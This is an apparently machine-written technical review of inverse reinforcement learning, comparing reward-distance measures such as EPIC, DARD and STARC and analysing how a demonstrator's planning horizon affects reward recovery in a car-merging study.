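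The result depends heavily on which trajectories are in the set. Suppose the experimenter adds a crash with speed, lane and proximity totals of 0, 0 and −50, so that it returns −50 under all three rewards:

| Set of trajectories | Correlation for P | Correlation for Q |
|---|---|---|
| The original three | −0.33 | 0.97 |
| The same three and a crash | 0.997 | 0.75 |

Including one crash reverses the order, because the difference between crashing and not crashing is so large that P's mistakes about the other three trajectories hardly affect the correlation. A merging test needs crashes in its sample to detect a wrong collision weight, but evaluators should also report the correlation without them.

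Shaping can distort this measure too if the trajectories start in different places. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) found a distance of 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 between two equivalent rewards for a point moving along a line.

### EPIC: removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues' own measure, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares rewards one transition at a time. A transition is a state s, an action a and the next state s′. EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form:

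C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently from distributions that the experimenter chooses. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the second term subtracts γΦ(s′). The third term adds Φ(s) back in the same way, and the last term cancels the remaining constants.

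A road with two equally likely states, ramp and lane, is enough to check this. The discount factor is 0.5, and the shaping gives the lane a potential of 10:

| Transition | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp to ramp | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Ramp to lane | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Lane to lane | 0 | −5 | 2 |
| Lane to ramp | −4 | −14 | −2 |

The original reward averages −2 for leaving either state, so the canonical value of moving from ramp to lane is −3 + 0.5(−2) + 2 + 0.5(2) = −1.

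EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation. The distance is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. In the table it is 0.55 between the original and shaped rewards, and 0 once both are in canonical form.

EPIC therefore ignores shaping, positive rescaling and added constants. Ignoring added constants can hide a real difference if an episode ends when the car has merged. In an earlier example, adding 2 to every step gave the slower merge the higher return, but the EPIC distance between the original and modified rewards would be 0 if computed only on the driving steps.

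Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the best driver for the recovered reward:

regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is large enough that neither the best driver under the true reward nor the best driver under the recovered reward makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sample. With K = 10, γ = 0.9, a reward of size 1 and a distance of 0.1, the bound is 160. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, regret cannot exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative in this case. It does guarantee that regret goes to zero as the distance does, even under unfamiliar dynamics, provided that the sample covers the transitions that occur there.

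### What the coverage distribution has to contain

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the distance predicts behaviour, using a maze in which a point mass steers round a wall to a goal. They learned rewards by several methods, trained new policies on them and measured the policies' return under the true reward. They then moved the wall and repeated the training. Policies trained on the true reward had returns of −5.2 in the original maze and −6.6 in the altered one.

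| Reward | EPIC distance, random driving | EPIC distance, random and expert driving | Return, original maze | Return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
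| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trains a reward together with a policy that imitates the expert. These imitating policies earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as an optimal policy, but new policies trained on the final rewards performed very poorly. The rewards were apparently reasonable only on the transitions that the imitating policies made. Evaluating the method by its imitating policies would not have revealed this.

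Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own distance measure fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near a false goal behind the wall, where it is higher. Random driving rarely reaches that area and expert driving almost never does, so the measured distance between the two rewards is 0.017 on random driving and 0.00005 on expert driving. Mixing the two kinds of driving raises the distance to 0.397, because the expert gets around the wall and the random actions then lead away from the true goal.

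If the sample contains only tidy merges, a recovered reward could overvalue driving beside the road without affecting the distance. The sample should combine the demonstrator's drives with random steering, near-collisions and off-road overtaking. It would also help to include drives produced by optimizing the recovered reward, because a controller that maximizes this reward will steer toward states where it is too high.

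EPIC is otherwise easy to compute for the merge, whose features depend only on the state. For a reward r(s), the canonical form reduces to γ(r(s′) − r̄), where r̄ is the average of r, so the EPIC distance is the Pearson distance between the true and recovered rewards over the sampled next states. Both rewards are weighted sums of the features, so computing this distance requires only the weights and the features' covariance matrix, not a model of the car's dynamics.

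### DARD: staying close to possible driving

A neural network that scores whole transitions is harder to compare. EPIC pairs states at random, so it also uses the network's values for transitions that no car can make. Suppose a merged car can't return to the ramp, and a learned reward function assigns that move −24 instead of −4 but matches the true reward on the other three transitions. The EPIC distance over the three possible transitions is then 0.07 instead of 0.

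Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, address this with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonical form to

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the car can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′ in one step. The experimenter must therefore know the dynamics or learn a model of them. The formula still uses rewards for some impossible transitions, because its last term pairs S′ with S″, which may not be reachable from S′. On the two-state road, that term can still include the reward for going from lane to ramp.

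Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on a task somewhat like traffic, in which an agent must reach a goal among moving balls. Policies trained on a neural network fitted to the shaped true reward earned 12.0, as much as policies trained on the shaped true reward itself. The network's distance from the truth was 0.028 under DARD and 0.690 under EPIC. In a robot-arm task, a reward learned from preferences led to a return of 33, compared with 82 for one fitted to reward labels. The preference reward was nevertheless slightly closer to the truth under EPIC, while DARD ranked the two correctly.

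DARD works badly when time steps are short and the reward is smooth, as Wulfe and colleagues found in Gleave's maze. The same problem clearly arises in the merge, where steps last 0.1 seconds. For the merge's state-based features, DARD compares the reward after a step with the average reward after the other steps the car could have taken. Steering changes the lane position only one step later, so if the car is heading straight along the road, the lane features are the same for every action and drop out of the comparison. DARD would mostly measure agreement about speed.

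Missing data also causes problems for both measures. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that the usual estimates divide by the full number of transitions, even if many are missing. They shaped a constant reward with random potentials of up to 20 on eight states, which should always give a canonical value of about zero. The standard deviation of EPIC's value was 0 with every transition sampled, 2.84 with a third missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, builds its averages from the transitions that tend to occur in the sample. In 28 tests of matching recovered rewards to the agents behind them, it was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 and than DARD in 24. The improvement matters most for logged rewards. In the merge, the experimenter can evaluate both reward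 functions at any state, so no values are missing.

### STARC and a stricter definition of regret

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), including Gleave, argue in *STARC* that EPIC provides neither an upper nor a lower bound on worst-case regret. This doesn't contradict the bound given earlier, because the two papers define regret differently.

EPIC's original regret bound concerns the optimal driving policy for each reward. Skalse and colleagues consider any two policies where the second's return under the recovered reward is at least as high as the first's. They define regret as the true return lost by switching from the first policy to the second, divided by the difference between the highest and lowest true returns any policy can achieve.

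In the first merging scene, that range is 3. P rates driving straight on (−10) above merging (−11), but switching from merging to driving straight on lowers the true return by the full 3, so P's worst-case regret is 1. The driver who is best under P loses only a third of the range. Q ranks all three trajectories correctly, but its worst-case regret is still above zero. A driver who merges 47% of the time and otherwise drives straight on gets about −26 under Q, the same as one who always overtakes, but the first driver's true return is −8.6 instead of −8. That loss of 0.6 is a fifth of the range.

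EPIC has no upper bound of this kind because of how it scales rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC's own bound extends to arbitrary pairs of drivers, but it grows with ‖R‖₂, which can be enormous when the range of returns is tiny. For example, a penalty of 1,000 on a transition that no car can make increases ‖R‖₂ and leaves the range of returns unchanged. Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has no lower bound of this kind, since two rewards can rank all drivers identically and still have a positive EPIC distance.

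STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances computed in three steps. The first is a canonical form that removes shaping and also any change in how reward is divided among possible next states, as long as the expected reward stays the same. The second divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. One suitable canonical form is

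E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the next state given by the dynamics and V(s) is the expected return of some fixed reference driver from state s. The formula measures how much better or worse action a is than that driver's usual behaviour. In the merge it would register the effect of steering on lane position, because V includes the later steps.

Every STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, up to constant factors, and is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all driving policies the same way. These guarantees hold for a single environment with a finite number of states. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, since regret is always zero in an environment where actions have no effect. EPIC does not depend on the dynamics, which is an advantage if a reward is meant for both a small car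 and a lorry, because STARC has to be computed separately for each vehicle.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small decision problems with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the canonical form above. Regret in this experiment counted only the best drivers, so the test didn't favour STARC's broader definition. The choice of size and distance measures also affected the correlation. Using absolute instead of squared differences raised it to 0.873 for STARC, and one poor combination of measures lowered it to 0.052 for EPIC's canonical form.

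STARC distances estimated from samples can be far from their exact values. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the exact distance is 0. The estimate for the negated reward was 1.71, so the ranking was correct, but 0.90 would look like a serious error to anyone who didn't know about the noise. An experimenter can measure this noise by including a shaped copy of the true reward among the candidates.

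Nyanhongo and colleagues object that finding V can take nearly as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison is supposed to avoid. This seems manageable for the merge. Because the reference driver never changes and the reward is a weighted sum, one set of simulated drives is enough to calculate V for every candidate.

### Rankings

A ranking measure uses only the order of the returns. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient as the agreement between a person's ranking of trajectories and the ranking by return. It is a version of Kendall's tau:

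(C − D) / √((C + D + X)(C + D + Y))

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. In a simulation, the true reward can provide the ranking instead of a person.

P agrees with the true reward on one pair of trajectories and disagrees on two, so its coefficient is −0.33. Q agrees on all three and scores 1. Adding the crash trajectory to the set raises P's coefficient to 0.33 and leaves Q's at 1. Q still scores higher because the coefficient gives a large penalty no more weight than a small one.

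A ranking of single trajectories doesn't show how much better one is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a reward that gives a safe drive 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, and add a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash. The gamble's expected return is 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The reward's ranking and the person's agree on five of the six pairs, for a coefficient of 0.67. A crash reward below −90 would correct the order.

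Q has the same problem. Under Q, a coin flip between merging and driving straight on is worth −25, which is better than overtaking at −26. Under the true reward, the coin flip is worse, at −8.5 compared with −8 for overtaking. Adding the coin flip to the set lowers Q's coefficient from 1 to 0.67.

The trajectories should differ widely in behaviour. Each pair must share a starting state or a distribution of starting states, because shaping can otherwise change how the trajectories rank. In a small gridworld, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those from 1,200. A merging scenario with several weights and rare crashes may need more than 12.

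*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the coefficient helps people choose reward weights. Eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, to match an expert's preferences. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the coefficient and 20% if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because one group had six people and the other had five.

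The same study turned the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC. Counting pairs gives an optimiser no gradient to follow, so Soft-TAC replaces each count with a smooth function of the difference in returns. The function levels off for large differences, which limits the influence of pairs that the reward can't fit. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, each objective was used to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track from pairs of drives in which the faster lap was preferred. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0, and the usual cross-entropy objective produced 0.5. Cars trained with the Soft-TAC weight averaged 270.7 seconds per lap, compared with 277.7 for the cross-entropy weight and 276.0 for the game's default weight of 1.0.

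From other preferences, Soft-TAC learned an aggressive style and a timid one. The aggressive style had a weight of 2.7 on overtaking and almost no collision penalty, while the timid style had no weight on overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4. These drivers had no true weights to compare with the learned ones, so the evidence for the learned rewards is that the cars behaved as intended. An experimenter who trains a reward this way should compute the coefficient on held-out pairs.

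### Learning only up to an equivalence class

The choice of equivalence class can also guide learning. Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure of agreement between rewards, such as the EPIC distance or a comparison of how two rewards rate a set of trajectories. The learner draws pairs of rewards from its posterior and selects the question whose answer is expected to bring them closest together by that measure. Once all the plausible rewards are equivalent, further questions have no value, even if the weights are still uncertain.

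In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked questions about one robot arm and the experimenters tested the reward on another. All three versions of the method did better than choosing questions by information gain. But the version that optimises a given measure isn't always the best by that measure. In a task of judging online comments, a version designed to predict people's answers overtook the trajectory-rating version on the measure that the trajectory-rating version optimises.

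### The scores side by side

All the scores in the table except the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient require a true reward. "Ignores" lists differences that leave the score unchanged, and "can miss" lists errors that may be present even when the score is good.

| Score | What else it needs | Ignores | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | matching features, standardised | overall scale | small weight errors that change the driving |
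| Log loss | a posterior that covers the true reward | how close the wrong candidates are | whether the remaining uncertainty affects driving |
| Regret, normalised return | a reliable controller, test scenes, a baseline for the normalised form | everything except the chosen trajectory | wrong rankings below the top, failures in other scenes |
| Correlation of returns | varied trajectories with a shared start | scale, constants in drives of equal length | errors that a few extreme trajectories outweigh |
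| EPIC | a broad sample of transitions | scale, shaping, constants | errors outside the sample, effects of episode length |
| DARD | a broad sample and a model of the dynamics | scale, shaping, constants | in the merge, errors in the lane weights |
| STARC | the dynamics or a simulator, a reference driver | anything that leaves the ranking of drivers unchanged | failures under other dynamics, small errors hidden by sampling noise |
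| Trajectory Alignment Coefficient | a ranking of varied trajectories with a shared start | the size of differences in return | errors about risk, unless the set includes gambles |

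## How the demonstrator's planning horizon changes what can be recovered

In the merging study the learner always knows whether the demonstrator plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. Chan and colleagues report these scores, with log loss and information gain in nats:

| Method | Score | Horizon 3 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Bayesian | Information gain | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
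| CIOC | Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| CIOC | Normalised return | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

A learner that ignored the driving would have a log loss of 1.386, so the Bayesian learner got almost nothing from the seven-step driver and about half of what it could have from the three-step driver. For CIOC, the cosines correspond to angles of about 3, 20 and 70 degrees between the true and recovered weights. The estimate from the seven-step driver is no better than a random guess, whose cosine with the true weights would typically have a size of 0.45 on a two-lane road (five reward features) or 0.41 on a three-lane road (six features).

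Chan and colleagues had expected the opposite, that someone who plans well would reveal more about their preferences than someone who plans badly.

### Merging or leaving the road

The seven-step driver merged between the two cars at every speed weight. The three-step and five-step drivers also merged when the weight was low, but when it was high enough they went off the road to pass the front car.

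Chan and colleagues don't list which weights led to which manoeuvre, but one can work it out from the log losses. If the learner can tell merging from overtaking and nothing finer, its log loss depends only on how the four weights split between the two manoeuvres:

| Horizon | Reported log loss | Split that fits | Log loss for that split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | two and two | ln 2 = 0.693 |
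| 5 | 0.824 | three and one | ¾ ln 3 = 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 | no split | ln 4 = 1.386 |

Since overtaking starts above some speed weight, the three-step driver must have merged at weights of 0.5 and 1 and overtaken at 2 and 4. The five-step driver probably overtook only at 4. This inference doesn't appear in the paper, but it matches all three results to within 0.003. If it is right, the Bayesian results depend almost entirely on the speed weight at which each driver switches from merging to overtaking.

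A rough model shows why that switching point would rise with the horizon. Slowing to the traffic's speed reduces the reward by 0.16w per step, where w is the speed weight. Suppose that a car leaving the road keeps its speed and that its lane penalty grows over seven steps as it drifts sideways: 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5 and 3.6. These penalties are invented, but sized to fit the splits above, and the model ignores replanning and braking time.

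| Horizon | Cost of slowing down | Cost of leaving the road | Driver overtakes if w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48w | 0.5 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.80w | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 1.12w | 9.1 | 8.13 |

The three-step driver leaves the road readily because most of the lane penalty comes after its plan ends. The penalty for slowing down starts immediately, so even a short plan includes some of it.

### Mutual information

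Chan and colleagues explain the effect with mutual information. Here it is the information gain of a learner who has the correct model of the driver and knows the whole policy, meaning what the driver would do in every state. For a reward θ and a planner d, which turns the reward into a policy d(θ), it is

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ))

where H stands for entropy. No inference method can improve on the prior's log loss by more than this on average.

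For a deterministic driver, the mutual information also can't exceed the entropy of the driver's behaviour. A driver with only two distinguishable manoeuvres can therefore convey at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however many candidate rewards there are. The three-step driver essentially reaches that limit.

Proposition 1 in the paper states that some irrational behaviour can fully reveal the reward even when rational behaviour reveals nothing about it. In the proof, one action gives a reward of θ, a positive whole number, and all others give 0. A rational agent always takes the rewarded action, whatever θ is. The possible policies are then numbered, and an irrational agent whose reward is θ follows policy number θ. With two states and two actions there are four policies, so a learner who knows the numbering can identify which of four rewards the agent has from its behaviour. Nobody has a bias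 like this, and the paper calls it artificial and contrived.

Proposition 2 makes the same claim for an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent. The proof needs one state and two actions. Action a₁ pays θ, which in this example is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and a₂ pays 0. A rational agent always takes a₁ because θ is positive. Its policy is the same for all four rewards, so the mutual information is 0. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes a₁ with probability

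P(a₁) = exp(β(θ + V)) / [exp(β(θ + V)) + exp(βV)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ))

V is the value of what comes afterwards. Both actions lead back to the same state, so V is the same for both and cancels. With β = 1, the probabilities for the four rewards are 0.731, 0.881, 0.953 and 0.982. They are all different, so a learner who knows the probability and β can solve for the reward:

θ = (1/β) ln[P(a₁) / (1 − P(a₁))]

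No uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is ln 4. The argument works for any number of rewards.

The proof assumes that the learner is given the exact choice probability, but in practice it has only the observed choices. In this example, a single choice provides 0.046 nats on average, about 3% of the ln 4 nats needed to identify one of the four rewards, and distinguishing a choice probability of 0.953 from one of 0.982 takes many choices. The four rewards are also multiples of one another, so a learner that wasn't given β couldn't distinguish them at all.

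Even when a₁ is the best action during the demonstrations regardless of the size of θ, that size can matter if the dynamics later change. Chan and colleagues show this with another example. Reaching state s₁ pays θ. Reaching s₂ pays 0 after action a₁ and −1 after a₂. During the demonstrations, a₁ always leads to s₁ and a₂ to s₂, so a rational agent always takes a₁. Afterwards, a₁ leads to s₂, while a₂ leads to s₁ with probability 2/7 and otherwise to s₂. Action a₁ now earns 0, and the expected reward of a₂ is (2θ − 5)/7, which is 1/7 if θ is 3 and −1/7 if θ is 2. The best action therefore depends on the size of θ, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would have revealed but the rational one did not.

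None of these proofs concerns planning horizons, and mutual information is awkward to apply to the merge. Changing the speed weight almost certainly changes even the seven-step driver's merge slightly, so with exact measurement the mutual information would be ln 4 for all three drivers. The log losses differ only because the Gaussian likelihood allows for noise, and with a smaller spread the seven-step driver might have looked informative too. The merge does show that a short horizon can make the differences between drivers large, which helps when observations are noisy.

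### The smaller tests

Before the merge, Chan and colleagues tested eight biases in the 20 random decision problems. The problems were small enough to compute the posterior exactly, so approximation error couldn't explain a poor score. Each action led at random to one of two states. Leaving any of three particular states gave a reward, and each of these rewards had four possible values, which gives the 64 candidates. The learner saw trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps.

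Seven of the eight biases had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational agent. The exception was prospect bias, a distorted response to gains and losses. With 30 steps, the biases with the lowest log losses were optimism, Boltzmann noise, and a misjudgement of one's control over events, which worked best when the agent greatly underestimated its control. The study also included three kinds of short-sightedness: a lower discount factor, a limited number of planning steps, and hyperbolic discounting, which is steep for the near future and shallow for the far future. Each helped at some setting, but none was among the best three biases.

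Chan and colleagues chose the best setting of each bias from the same data they used for the statistical comparison. The rational agent has no setting to tune, so this procedure exaggerates the advantage of the biases, though they simulated so many trajectories that it probably didn't create the whole advantage. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the finding applies only to well-chosen amounts of bias.

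The gridworld is a frozen lake of 5 by 5 cells. Each move has a one-in-five chance of going wrong, and falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10. Two cells hold prizes worth 0 to 4 each, which makes 25 candidate reward functions. A rational agent detours around the hole to reach a prize worth 4 whether the other prize is worth 0 or 1. An agent that plans five steps ahead goes for the smaller prize if it is worth more than 0, so an observer can tell the two reward functions apart from its route.

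A short horizon can also hide preferences. In another of the paper's gridworld examples, an agent that plans four steps or fewer considers only the nearer prize, so an observer can't tell from its route how much it values the farther one. A short horizon gives more evidence about preferences over what happens soon and less about preferences over what happens later. The merge tested only the learner's knowledge of the speed weight, and speed is the feature that responds fastest to the controls. If the unknown had been a weight on something several seconds ahead, the short-horizon drivers would probably have done worse.

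### How far the merging result depends on the set-up

The ranking of the horizons depends on which four speed weights are on the list. The seven-step driver must also stop merging at some weight, because eventually slowing to 0.8 costs more than any lane penalty. With the switching points from the rough model, other lists would have given these log losses:

| Speed weights tested | Horizon 3 | Horizon 5 | Horizon 7 |
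|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.693 | 0.824 | 1.386 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 0.824 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1.386 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| 4, 8, 16, 32 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0.693 |

In the last row, only the seven-step driver is informative. The exact numbers depend on the invented penalties, but the reversal requires only that drivers with longer planning horizons switch at higher weights, as the reported results suggest they do.

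Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. In this scene, that would mean teaching them to swerve off the road, which is informative but not something anyone wants from a driver. In the rough model, a road-edge penalty of 1 for each step off the road after the first raises the three-step driver's switching point to 5.2, and all three drivers then merge instead of overtaking at all four tested weights.

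The seven-step driver, the study's stand-in for a rational human, also plans only 0.7 seconds ahead. In *ZipMPC* (2025), a racing controller completed a lap in 9.10 seconds when planning 5 steps ahead, 8.56 seconds with 10 steps, and 8.29 seconds with 25 steps. Planning 35 steps ahead brought no further improvement. The two studies use different cars and step lengths, so these results don't transfer directly to the seven-step driver, but they show how much a controller can still gain by planning beyond the first few steps. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) adds a long-horizon layer to a short-horizon driving planner to bring its choices closer to the best overall solution.

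A driver who looked several seconds ahead might be informative again. The demonstrator gains 0.4 units per second on the traffic, so it needs 2.5 seconds, or 25 steps, to pull one unit ahead. A driver who plans that far can consider staying in the left lane at full speed and merging in front of both cars. Drivers who care a lot about speed would presumably do this, and the others would slow down and merge sooner. Seven steps may be long enough to deter a driver from leaving the road but too short to reveal this alternative. If so, the uninformative driver in the study has an intermediate planning horizon, and we can infer little about rational driving from it.

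### The CIOC results

The CIOC results don't fit well with Chan and colleagues' explanation that short horizons help by making behaviour more varied, though they present them as further evidence for it. The CIOC tests used only demonstrations with a speed weight of 1, and if the splits above are right, all three drivers merged at that weight. CIOC also doesn't compare merging with overtaking. Something else must have lowered the cosine to 0.350, perhaps a seven-step drive that wasn't a local optimum of the total reward. The 0.999 may partly reflect the optimiser's start at the true weights.

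Horizon 3 ranks first on cosine similarity and horizon 5 on normalised return. One true reward and three conditions, without error bars, are not enough to show whether either difference would recur with another speed weight or starting position. Horizon 7 ranks last on both scores, so its position is better supported than the order of the other two, though the evidence still comes from a single condition.

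Chan and colleagues also don't say which planning horizon they used when they optimised the recovered rewards to compute the returns. Weights within 3 degrees of the true weights gave a return of only 0.939. If a three-step controller drove the car, its short horizon might explain the 0.061 shortfall from 1. Running the same controller on the true weights would have shown how much of the shortfall came from the horizon.

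The horizon used for this step can matter even when the recovered reward explains the demonstrations perfectly. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study controllers that replan at every time step under linear dynamics and quadratic costs. In their test, the demonstrator planned ten steps ahead. Its state cost had three unknown parameters, but only two numbers determined how its actions depended on the state, so different costs could produce identical behaviour.

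Jin and colleagues used eight noise-free observations to recover a cost that differed from the true one by 0.24. Their theory implies that any cost that fits those eight actions exactly also gives the right action in every other state, if the controller again plans ten steps ahead. The average error in the action was 0.16 with a four-step controller and 0.38 with a two-step controller. Copying the demonstrator's actions directly gave much larger errors of 0.70 and 1.86, because a copied policy can't adapt to a new horizon. A different controller could likewise change the three returns in the merging study, and perhaps their order.

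### Varied behaviour and short horizons

The merge dynamics alone show that a shorter planning horizon doesn't always make the reward easier to recover. Steering affects the lane position one step late, so a driver who plans only one step ahead has no reason to steer. With the left lane clear, it would drive straight on at 1.2 whatever its speed weight, and the learner's log loss would return to 1.386. Somewhere between one step and three, a longer horizon therefore makes the driving more informative.

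A theorem in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) also supports using longer horizons. It shows that the number of different policies that can be optimal as the reward varies never falls as the discount factor rises. This number starts at one when only the immediate reward matters and approaches nearly every possible policy as the discount factor approaches 1. It starts at one only if the same action in a given state has the highest immediate reward under every candidate reward function. In the merge, the candidates differ over the first few steps but lead to the same choice over seven. Whether a short or a long horizon produces more variety therefore depends on when the candidate rewards conflict.

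Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that IRL generally can't learn enough about a hyperbolic discounter's reward to identify the truly optimal policy. In the random decision problems, the learner nevertheless inferred rewards better from hyperbolic discounters than from rational agents. The two results are compatible because that learner only had to choose among 64 rewards, while Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward.

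The idea that varied behaviour reveals the reward has better support. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, start with an optimal agent and add worse ones whose maximum loss is known. An added agent helps only if it sometimes acts differently from the optimal one. For example, suppose the optimal agent chooses A₁ in some state. The learner then knows only that the reward for A₁ is at least as high as the reward for A₂. Now suppose a second agent chooses A₂ there but otherwise behaves identically. If the learner knows that this agent loses at most 0.1, it can conclude that the two rewards differ by at most 0.1.

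In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove that demonstrators can be enough even if none is optimal, as long as together they rule out the wrong rewards. A new demonstrator is guaranteed to narrow the set of possible rewards if its known maximum loss is smaller than the share of its time spent on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If earlier demonstrators covered 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time on others, the guarantee requires a maximum loss below 0.004, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The off-road overtake provides new coverage, but the learner would also have to know how much true reward the overtaking driver gives up, which is hard before learning the reward.

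Combining demonstrations from drivers with different horizons may work better than looking for the single best horizon. Cao and colleagues show that demonstrations under two different discount factors can determine a shared reward up to a constant, provided the amount of randomness in the agents' choices is known. The merge is a simple example. At a speed weight of 2, only the three-step driver overtakes, and at 4, the five-step driver does too. A learner that saw both drivers could identify either of these weights and would confuse only 0.5 with 1. Its log loss would be 0.347, half the best reported value.

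That calculation requires knowing both horizons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. More rewards fit the experts' behaviour when the discount factors are unknown. In the paper's experiments with more than two experts, however, only a small range of discount factors could explain everyone's behaviour, so a learner could often recover both the discount factors and the reward.

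No one appears to have published a replication of the merging test. A useful one would test horizons from 1 step to at least 30, using a fine grid of speed weights and several starting positions, and record the speed weights at which each driver changes manoeuvre. Researchers could do this before running any inference, because these switching points would show which rewards lead to different manoeuvres at each horizon.

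## When the learner assumes the wrong horizon or the wrong kind of driver

All the scores in the merging study come from a learner that uses the exact number of steps the demonstrator plans ahead. That number is unknown for human drivers, so a learner working from real driving data has to assume one.

The merge gives an idea of what a wrong assumption costs. If the splits inferred from the reported log losses are right, the three-step driver overtakes at speed weights of 2 and 4, the five-step driver overtakes only at 4, and the seven-step driver always merges. Suppose the learner sees only which manoeuvre the car made, and allows a 1% chance of a manoeuvre that its model doesn't predict. Its log loss, averaged over the four speed weights, would be:

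| Demonstrator's horizon | Learner assumes 3 | Learner assumes 5 | Learner assumes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.71 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 1.85 | 0.83 | 1.39 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 1.39 |

A learner that ignored the driving would score 1.39. Wrongly assuming a horizon of three or five steps gives a worse score in every case. Assuming seven steps does no harm, but only because the learner then expects every driver to merge and learns nothing from either manoeuvre.

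A learner that assumes too long a horizon overestimates the driver's speed weight, and one that assumes too short a horizon underestimates it. For example, a three-step driver with a speed weight of 2 overtakes, but a learner that assumes five steps predicts overtaking only at a weight of 4. A seven-step driver with a weight of 4 merges, and a learner that assumes three steps treats this as evidence for a weight of 0.5 or 1.

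### Treating a biased driver as a noisy one

Most IRL methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, so that their mistakes are random. Chan and colleagues tested this assumption on demonstrators with systematic biases. In the random decision problems, they inferred each reward twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a Boltzmann model with β = 10. Using the wrong model increased the log loss by much more than the log loss varied between biases, and the result could be worse than keeping the prior.

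They also found large harm in the car task, but this evidence is harder to judge because they show it in a graph without numbers and don't explain how they calculated a Boltzmann likelihood for continuous driving.

The mistake shows up in the gridworld where a short-sighted agent considers only the nearer of two prizes. A Boltzmann-rational agent would head for the near prize only if the far one wasn't worth much more. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that the agent doesn't care much about the far prize.

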